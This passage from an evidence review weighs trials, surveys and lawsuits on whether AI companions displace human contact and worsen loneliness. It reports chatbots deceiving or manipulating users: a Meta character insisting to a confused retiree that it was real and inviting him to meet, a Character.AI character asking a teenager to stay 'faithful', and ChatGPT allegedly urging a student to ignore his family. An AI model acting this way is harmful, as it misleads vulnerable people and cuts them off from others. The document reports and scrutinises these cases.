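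This is reassuring about politics, but less so about relationships. A user may go weeks without mentioning tariffs to a chatbot but could mention their husband every evening, so a tendency to blame the husband would have more chances to influence the user than a slant on tariffs. Nobody has run the same experiment on how people see their partners or friends.

### Compared with word games, or with a stranger

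The trials described so far mostly compare one kind of AI with another. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared using a chatbot with an activity that didn't involve AI. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and those who finished the study did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

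Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on a broader scale of social health, or on how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, only 155 people finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other. A trial of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but would usually miss anything much smaller. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

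People who wanted more company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it that way tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Their social health scores showed no such pattern, so they may have overestimated the help. Some participants attributed a mind to the word games, and they too tended to report larger social effects, so part of the link between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting benefits may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

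UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues of 296 students in their first semester of university. Each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li said the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the fellow student.

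This seems to contradict the experiments in which 15 minutes with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger, but feeling better after each conversation is different from being less lonely after two weeks of them. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, for example, loneliness fell even among people who had no chatbot. A stranger may also have more to offer over time, because by the tenth day she is an acquaintance who knows about yesterday's exam and might be in the same lecture tomorrow.

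Most first-semester students have just left their friends behind and are looking for new ones. A 50-year-old with a settled social life might gain less from texting a stranger.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The trial ran between May and July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep the comparison group from dropping out.

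A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices, but it could have missed someone who used a different assistant on their phone. Participants earned a bonus of $80 for keeping to the two-week break or $5.71 for keeping to the one-day break. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their break.

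The participants used ChatGPT mostly as a tool, not as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of the long break, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower |
| Social support | 0.10 higher |
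| In-person interactions | 0.18 higher |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 higher, not statistically significant |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant change |
| Time spent working | No significant change |

In short daily surveys, the two-week group also reported more social interactions than the one-day group. The difference grew over the two weeks, perhaps because people were gradually resuming old habits. The difference in time spent socializing also grew, though on average it wasn't statistically significant.

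Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges in which people ask each other for help. Someone without ChatGPT may have to ask a colleague for ideas or a relative for a recipe, and the conversation can then turn to other things. If so, AI could reduce human contact simply by providing answers more quickly than people do, even if nobody prefers its company. Most predictions instead describe people coming to prefer AI because it is patient and agreeable.

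Participants' own accounts only weakly support this explanation. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and 42% little or no change. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 18.8% described seeking out more interaction in general and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Blocking a video app might also have had those last two effects. Earlier experiments in which people gave up social media also found that they did more offline.

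### How much weight the result can bear

The effect on loneliness was small, at about 0.1 of a standard deviation. If the two groups started out alike, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.028 assuming a two-sided test. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large. Their registered plan was to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all five. The planned method gave estimates of similar size.

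All the social outcomes were self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up ChatGPT. A person who has gone without AI for two weeks may expect to have become more sociable, and so may remember more conversations. However, participants didn't report feeling better in general, which they probably would have if they had simply been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Phone records or location data would be a better check on how often people met.

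The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who depend on it most would presumably have refused. Some who agreed may already have wanted to spend less time on screens and more with friends, in which case the block helped them do so. An office that banned ChatGPT for everyone might get a different result.

The money itself could also have affected the results, since an extra $74 would pay for a few evenings out. If people got the bonus only after the break, it can't explain what happened during those two weeks, but it could have influenced the follow-up results.

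Zhao and colleagues also tested whether more contact explained the fall in loneliness. People who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end, as were those who enjoyed their interactions more. But the researchers randomly assigned only the break, so something else could have made people both more sociable and less lonely. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness also fell more among those who had held an account for longer, as one would expect if AI gradually replaces the habit of asking people. But people who had used it for more minutes a day benefited no more than lighter users. If each question to ChatGPT had replaced a question to a person, the heaviest users should have gained the most contact by stopping.

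Despite the design, more people dropped out of the one-day group. By the final survey it had lost 26% of its members, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Dropout can create a false effect if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, sociable people might have been too busy to keep answering surveys for a small bonus, which would leave the one-day group looking lonelier. A rough calculation shows how strong this pattern would have to be:

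needed difference between stayers and leavers = gap between the groups ÷ share who left

Suppose the break had no effect and only the one-day group's dropouts differed from those who stayed. To produce a gap of 0.10, those dropouts would need to have ended up about 0.4 of a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed, relative to where each had started. A difference that large is possible but not very likely. The researchers also reweighted their data to allow for the unequal dropout and got similar results.

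Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 of a standard deviation. The margins of error are too wide to say whether the effect had grown. Its persistence is surprising because people could use AI again. The two-week group reported using it less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps some people had kept up the habit of asking colleagues for help. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this survey, including 66% of the one-day group and 76% of the two-week group, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

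OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and it is unlikely to have wanted this result. The trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use reduces human contact, though it needs repeating with a larger sample and a measure of contact that doesn't rely on memory.

### Giving and taking away compared

The trials conflict less than they seem to. Ten extra minutes of conversation with a chatbot take little time and replace few questions to other people, so they may leave a person's social life much as it was, whereas a block affects every question that person would have asked AI in a day. An effect of 0.10 would also have been far too small for the Replika trial to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki found no fall in requests for practical information on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, but people may have kept asking strangers online while asking colleagues and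 relatives less.

The trials also didn't measure effects on participants' friends and relatives, such as a brother whose sister phoned him for a recipe because she couldn't ask ChatGPT.

| Trial | Length and sample | Comparison | Loneliness | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, 981 people | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Very slightly lower with voice than with text | No clear difference between voice and text |
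| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 people | Friendlier or colder AI | No clear effect on a score that included loneliness | No clear effect on the same score, which included social ties |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | Sycophantic or neutral AI | No clear effect on feeling understood by people, the nearest measure | Same amount of time, slightly less satisfying |
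| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, 183 people | Replika or word games | No effect detected | No effect detected on social health |
| UBC News | 2 weeks, 296 students | Fellow student, AI or journal | Fell only with the fellow student | Part of the treatment for those texting a student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, 625 people | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 0.10 of a standard deviation lower after the longer break | In-person interactions 0.18 higher |

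## Surveys, usage records and year-long studies

Unlike most of these trials, surveys and usage records cover what people do when nobody has assigned them a chatbot. Two recent studies also followed people for about a year. All of these are weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but they include long-standing habits and heavy users, which a trial of a few weeks can easily miss.

### How many people use AI for company

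In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong friendship with someone they saw in person.

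Most of the young people who used AI for company must therefore have had a friend as well. Only about 7% of the sample had no such friendship, so even if all of them had used an AI companion, another 26% of the sample, or nearly four in five companion users, would have had both. But "strong" may overstate the quality of these friendships. According to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, 93% had a close friend they saw in person, but only 41% rated that friendship as highly supportive and close.

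Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, though Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI or using AI made them lonelier. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of Australian users gave it a high rating, compared with 12% of Polish users.

Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, got a similar figure from 11 countries, with more than a third of adolescents and young adults saying they had an AI companion (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is a weak test, since most people have a relative they would never confide in.

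The reported share of American teenagers who use AI companions varies greatly with the question asked. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters had ever used one and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. The three-quarters who had ever used one may include teenagers who tried it once for fun and weren't looking for a friend.

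The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", meaning that they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was amusement, so someone who asked ChatGPT for a limerick would count. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 of these users further questions in May 2026, and their answers allow narrower definitions. The last column of the table multiplies the percentage who gave each answer by 27%.

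| Answer | Share of companion users | Share of all American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for at least one of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Sometimes chats with AI just to feel less alone | 38% | 10% |
| Uses a chatbot daily, for any purpose | 36% | 10% |
| Considers AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% | 6% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |

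The experts who forecast the growth of AI companionship started from a 2025 poll in which 6% of American adults used AI for companionship every day. That figure is compatible with the 27% figure. Anyone who uses a chatbot for company every day must be among the 10% who use one daily for any purpose, so the daily figure for companionship can't be much higher than 10%. The prediction is that people will come to prefer AI's company, and so far about 3% of American adults online do.

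### What usage records add

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but companies have records of what people typed. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Practical guidance made up 28.8%, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%.

The share of messages that are personal can be much smaller than the share of people who send them. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages, and ten of them each send 19 about their personal lives while the other 90 send none. Personal messages then make up 190 of 10,000, or 1.9%, even though 10% of the users confide in the chatbot. Some personal conversations may also be counted under other categories. If a woman asks for help wording an apology to her sister, her message might count as writing.

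ChatGPT's records also leave out the apps people use for company or role-play. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, and 237 of them shared their chats. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of these sessions, and 68% included romantic or intimate role-play. The users who volunteered their chats may not be typical, but the difference from ChatGPT's 1.9% is too large for that to explain most of it.

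Even on Character.AI, only 11.8% of people surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of these descriptions may reflect role-play. Someone who flirts with a vampire character may be lonely or may be enjoying the story, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't always tell which from a transcript.

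None of these figures covers how much time users spend with other people.

### A year with Character.AI users

In a panel study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Participants completed the first survey between September 2024 and September 2025. Both surveys covered how much chatbots had become part of participants' daily lives, whether participants used them as companions, and how much they confided in them. Both also included six questions about well-being, covering loneliness, life satisfaction and support from other people. Only the second survey covered how much time participants spent with others in person.

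Of the 439 people who returned, 108, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described their relationship with chatbots as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This suggests people who start with a tool or a game can come to see it as something more like a companion, at least if they keep using it.

The table gives the main results for intensity of use, a score that combines how long people used chatbots, how attached they felt to them and how much chatbots had become part of their routine.

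| What the researchers compared | Standardised association |
|---|---|
| Intensity at the start and well-being a year later, allowing for intensity at follow-up | −0.03, not significant |
| Intensity and time with people in person, both at follow-up | −0.17 |
| Time with people in person and well-being, both at follow-up | about 0.14 |
| Intensity and well-being, both at follow-up, allowing for time with people | −0.06, not significant |

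People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The paper's abstract says that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between sustained use and well-being, but the figures support a weaker claim. The part of the link that runs through in-person contact is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.024, and the rest is −0.06, so in-person contact accounts for less than 30% of the total. The researchers rely on the −0.06 not being statistically significant, but this only means that it could be zero.

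A bigger problem is that the questions about time spent with chatbots and time spent with people both covered the previous week. Someone who had flu that week would probably have seen fewer people, used chatbots more and felt worse, even if the chatbot had no effect. A longer-lasting cause, such as moving to a new city, could produce the same pattern. Nobody answered a question about in-person contact at the start, so the study can't show that contact fell, let alone that it fell after people began using chatbots more.

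Zhang and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys as a weighted mix of what they reported at the start and at follow-up. Greater use was linked to lower well-being in every version, but the link weakened as the simulation gave more weight to the first survey. That could mean recent use matters most, or that people in a bad period use chatbots more and feel worse at the same time.

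The loss of 63% of the sample matters, but it is less alarming than it sounds. Most of those people had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, and could not be contacted again. People leave a survey website for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. But heavier users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, so the follow-up sample contained too few of both. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't correct for what happened to people afterwards.

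### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times in a year, which gave them a better chance of working out the order of events. In each round, participants said how lonely they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

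Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially in each round. The average frequency of social use didn't change significantly over the year, which is some evidence against a rapid shift towards AI companionship among adults. However, a year is a short time, and some participants may have dropped out for reasons connected with their chatbot use.

Folk and Dunn then tested whether each measure predicted the other four months later. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. But they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of how connected people felt to others, lower connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict lower connection.

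The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she finds the first direction intuitive and the second more surprising. The second finding could still be right, because a feeling of isolation may change sooner than a broad and stable sense of connection. But running several exploratory tests raises the chance of a false positive, and Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution.

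When loneliness and chatbot use each predict an increase in the other, how bad the cycle gets depends on the size of the effects. Suppose that a person who becomes one standard deviation lonelier then uses chatbots 0.1 of a standard deviation more, and that the same rule applies in the other direction. After eight months, the extra chatbot use has added only 0.01 of a standard deviation to their loneliness, so the feedback would fade almost at once. If both effects were 0.7, the added loneliness would be about 0.5 of a standard deviation, which could seriously harm people.

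The order of events also doesn't rule out a hidden cause. The major events the researchers asked about, such as breakups and moving house, didn't predict more chatbot use, so sudden upheavals are a less likely explanation. But gradual changes, such as slowly falling out with friends, are harder to capture in a list of events. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

### Confiding in a chatbot

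The 2025 survey of Character.AI users, since published in Nature Human Behaviour, examined what happens when people confide in chatbots. The same team recruited participants for both the survey and the panel from the same website, so the two groups probably overlap and the studies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users with similar intensity of use, apparently in points on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was larger among intensive users and among people who found it easy to tell chatbots personal things. The table gives the gap at different levels, calculated from the coefficients in Zhang and colleagues.

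| Gap in well-being between companionship users and other users | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| By willingness to confide | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

People who used the chatbot for companionship had considerably lower well-being than other users if they confided in it a great deal, but about the same well-being if they confided little. In human friendships, by contrast, confiding usually goes with closeness and higher well-being.

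One possible reason is that a chatbot can't confide in return, and may respond badly to someone in distress. But people in distress also have more distressing things to confide. Of the more personal conversations, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. One user remembered foster parents who had called them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. That person would very likely have scored low on well-being even without Character.AI.

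The result is also less secure than the size of the gaps suggests. Only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots, a definition that covered about half the sample, these users still had lower well-being, but the gap no longer grew significantly with more intense use or more confiding. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because the researchers surveyed each person only once and couldn't observe anyone getting lonelier.

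People tell chatbots some things they would otherwise have told no one. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 39% of companion users said they occasionally told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. One wrote that she never talked to her friends about arguments with her boyfriend over intimacy, but did describe them to ChatGPT. If she would have kept quiet anyway, telling ChatGPT didn't replace a conversation with her friends. But it may have removed the pressure that would eventually have made her talk to one of them.

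### Whether companions help the connected and harm the isolated

Another argument is that AI companions could widen the gap between people with friends and people without. Someone with friends can use a chatbot for amusement or advice, check its opinions with them, and put it away when one calls, but someone with nobody else may come to depend on it and then make even less effort to meet people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies finding that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among people with little social support.

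The Character.AI survey only partly supports this argument. People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, and they confided more, but they weren't heavier users overall. Companionship users had lower well-being, and the gap was about the same whether they had many close ties or few. However, there were so few companionship users that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

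For intensity of use, the figures point away from the argument. Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor well-being. These people did have lower well-being than people with many close ties. However, the coefficients in the paper imply that they were doing much better than people with equally small networks who used chatbots lightly:

| Expected well-being compared with the average user | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
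|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Many close ties | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Here "few", "many", "light" and "heavy" mean one standard deviation below or above average. The gap in well-being between people with many ties and people with few is 1.24 among light users and 0.80 among heavy users. It narrows because heavy users with few ties have much higher well-being than light users with few ties. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but this pattern is closer to what we would expect if chatbots helped isolated people.

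It would also be premature to conclude that more intense use improves well-being. The intensity score includes how proud people are of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about their hobbies. In the smaller set of users who shared their chats, more intense use didn't go with higher well-being.

Two surveys from Asia also fit badly with the inequality argument. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger for people with fewer human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest people. Neither finding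 shows that AI helped. Older people who can manage a chatbot may also be healthier or get more help from their grandchildren.

The Guangzhou survey suggests one way to reconcile these results. Among people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after the researchers controlled for how often they used it and how much human support they had. An AI companion might therefore help an isolated person who enjoys it, but harm her if she feels she can't do without it. But loneliness could also make people dependent.

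The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots is better evidence on cause, and in it people with weaker social networks fared no worse than others. But it was too short to test the effects of years of dependence. Some isolated people also have little human contact to lose. One respondent to Elon's survey was very isolated because of poor health and relied on AI to meet their social needs.

### The dispute over "addiction"

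Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies don't establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Psychologists use both terms more strictly than people who worry about dependence, who often describe users as addicted or attached to AI companions. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) explains the definitions the reviewers used.

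In attachment theory, people are attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them for comfort in distress, feel safe enough to explore the world because of them, and are upset when separated from them. A man who chats with Replika every night and misses it on holiday meets part of this definition. To be attached, he would also have to rely on it when something went wrong and be bolder in the rest of his life because it was there. Use is problematic only if people lose control over it, let it crowd out other priorities or carry on despite real harm, so using a chatbot for comfort every evening isn't problematic by itself.

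The review is a useful warning against treating a high score on an "attachment" questionnaire as a diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that nobody becomes addicted. Some of its 12 studies involved robots and older scripted chatbots, which were probably much less absorbing than current companions. The original records of the literature search were also lost, so the team had to reconstruct the set of studies and doesn't claim to have found every relevant one.

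Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, found many more signs of addiction in what users write. They identified 8,207 accounts of interactions in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, then looked for six signs, including anxiety after quitting, failed attempts to stop and damage to offline relationships. One user wrote of being anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend but feeling bad while chatting because he wasn't real.

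The signs differed with the role the AI played. Posts about romantic partners often described using the AI to improve one's mood (38%). Posts about AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) more often described disruption to people's lives, even though users also credited these roles with practical benefits such as personal growth. This is a reason to worry about other roles as well as AI girlfriends and boyfriends, since consulting a coach about every decision may disrupt a person's life more than saying goodnight to a virtual partner.

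But posts on Reddit can't show how common addiction is. People are more likely to write about a crisis than about ordinary use, and from the largest community, r/CharacterAI, the researchers took only posts that had been popular with other members. They inferred the signs of addiction from the text without examining anyone. Some of the signs, such as using a chatbot to improve one's mood, are weak evidence on their own, since people also use music, running and phone calls for that.

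About a quarter of the Character.AI users who returned to the panel had stopped within roughly a year, which suggests that many users can stop. The heaviest users at the start were the most likely to continue, which is consistent with either addiction or enjoyment of a favourite pastime.

Whether someone is addicted to an AI companion matters less for the prediction about human contact than how many hours they spend with it and what those hours replace. A man could spend two hours with a companion every evening, be able to stop whenever he liked and not meet any definition of addiction, but see his friends half as often as before. Another could be miserable about a habit he can't break and have given up only television.

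### Practice for human contact

Some people use AI to help them deal with other people. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users said they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with others, and 51% found it very or moderately helpful with social situations. About 17% had used it in the previous six months to role-play situations they might face. One respondent had asked AI how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. Only 6% said that their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people.

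These answers are evidence that many conversations with AI are about human relationships, but they don't show that those relationships improve. People can also misjudge the help they get, as some participants in the Replika trial may have done. Research cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that some users may gain social confidence while others risk becoming more isolated.

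Advice from AI can also lead to one human conversation while replacing another. A woman who has quarrelled with her brother might ask ChatGPT how to make up with him, then ring him that evening. Before chatbots, she might have rung a friend for advice first. In the Elon survey, she would count as someone AI had helped with a social situation, even though she hadn't rung her friend.

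## Individual cases and the restrictions that followed

Surveys and trials can easily miss harm that is severe but rare. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 users would have only an 18% chance of including anyone who was harmed. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in late 2025, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). At the same rate, more than 2,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

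A well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it might come about, but not how common it is or what would have happened without the chatbot. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 2,800 of an app's 20 million users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect, so deaths among users aren't enough to show that an app raises the risk. The number of lawsuits doesn't reliably measure the harm either, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, and some parents had never heard of the app.

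### The Character.AI lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. A 2025 order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* sets out her account. The judge had to treat it as true because she was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

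Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left a school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters, which he felt he had fallen in love with. That character had asked him to stay faithful and not to encourage other women's interest in him.

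If this account is right, it describes displacement in one boy's life and part of how it happened, but it can't rule out other causes. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. These conditions may have led him both to withdraw and to seek comfort in a chatbot.

Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the company designed its chatbots to keep children engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships" in their lives (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). The company pointed to its safety features, including suicide-prevention resources that it announced on the day she sued. Its lawyers also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects what chatbots write. The judge was "not prepared" to accept this argument so early in the case and let the lawsuit proceed (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit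 over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments*).

The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide, also sued. Her mother had assumed that Juliana was texting friends. CBS News read more than 300 pages of her conversations with a chatbot character called Hero. At first she told it about trouble with friends and difficult classes, and later she told it 55 times that she felt suicidal. A friend who heard this even once might have told an adult, though without the chatbot Juliana might have told nobody. The company expressed sympathy for the families and said it had always prioritised safety.

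In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They didn't disclose the terms. In *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Nolan (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlements mean no trial in these cases will decide whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

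Families have also sued OpenAI. One case concerns a 23-year-old graduate student who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to ignore his family. Another concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for his death.

### A chatbot that insisted it was real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently become confused. "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta, sent him romantic messages on Facebook Messenger, suggested that they meet, and gave him an address in New York. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it assured him that it was. In March 2025 he set off in the dark to catch a train, fell, and died three days later from his injuries. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed these events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree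 to New York*, using chat transcripts and interviews with Wongbandue's family.

Meta had labelled the character as AI, with a notice at the top of the conversation that the messages were AI-generated and the letters "AI" in small type under the character's name. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the profile had a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark profiles as authentic. Meta's internal rules did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting.

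Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed such claims. After Reuters asked about its rules, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

Wongbandue's case is weak evidence for displacement. His whole conversation with the chatbot was about a thousand words long, so it can't have taken much of his time, and his family spent the day trying to keep him at home. He also didn't prefer AI to people, since he thought he was going to visit a woman. The case is better evidence that an AI label can fail when the chatbot contradicts it.

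### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People who rely on an AI companion also rely on the company that runs it. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, soon after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Chatbots that had played the role of lovers for months began refusing sexual conversation. After protests, the company restored the feature in March for people who had joined before the change.

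*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), another study led by Julian De Freitas, examined how users reacted. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. After the update, some users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who felt this way tended to mourn it and value the new version less. In further surveys, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other possessions and products. However, people who answer a survey about Replika are probably among its more devoted users.

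OpenAI provoked a larger protest in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, then retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some people had lost a tool they had built their work around, while others had lost a particular companion, such as "Rui", whose user felt that Rui couldn't exist on any other model. One person wished for a chance to say goodbye. Users' lack of choice helped turn their private disappointment into a protest.

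The campaign can't show how many people felt this way. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably understates the attachment, because people had to pay to use the model.

Many of them called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by scoring replies from GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models to people in emotionally difficult situations. It found no clear difference in empathy, though the newer models were better at recognising a crisis. Both were smaller models, not the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o, so the users may still have been right that the replacement was colder. They may also have missed a familiar manner that an empathy score would not capture.

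*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In about 22% of the community's discussions of AI models, users described a companion's personality drifting even though the model version was supposedly the same.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that this kind of grief is hard to resolve because the loss is ambiguous. The app still opens and the companion may still have its old name, but it no longer seems to be the same individual. Popular accounts of grief describe stages that lead to acceptance, which suits a final loss. The paper instead supports a model in which people alternate between facing the loss and getting on with their lives. It proposes that companies give users a way to look back on the relationship when it ends, but warns that too much commemoration could prolong dependence on the companion.

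Human friends also leave and die, but a company can take AI companions away from thousands of people at once. People who lose an AI companion may be too embarrassed to mention it, whereas they could usually mourn a human friend with others who knew them. Still, grief alone isn't evidence that a companion had replaced people, and the posts about GPT-4o don't show how often their authors saw anyone else.

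### Character.AI's bankruptcy

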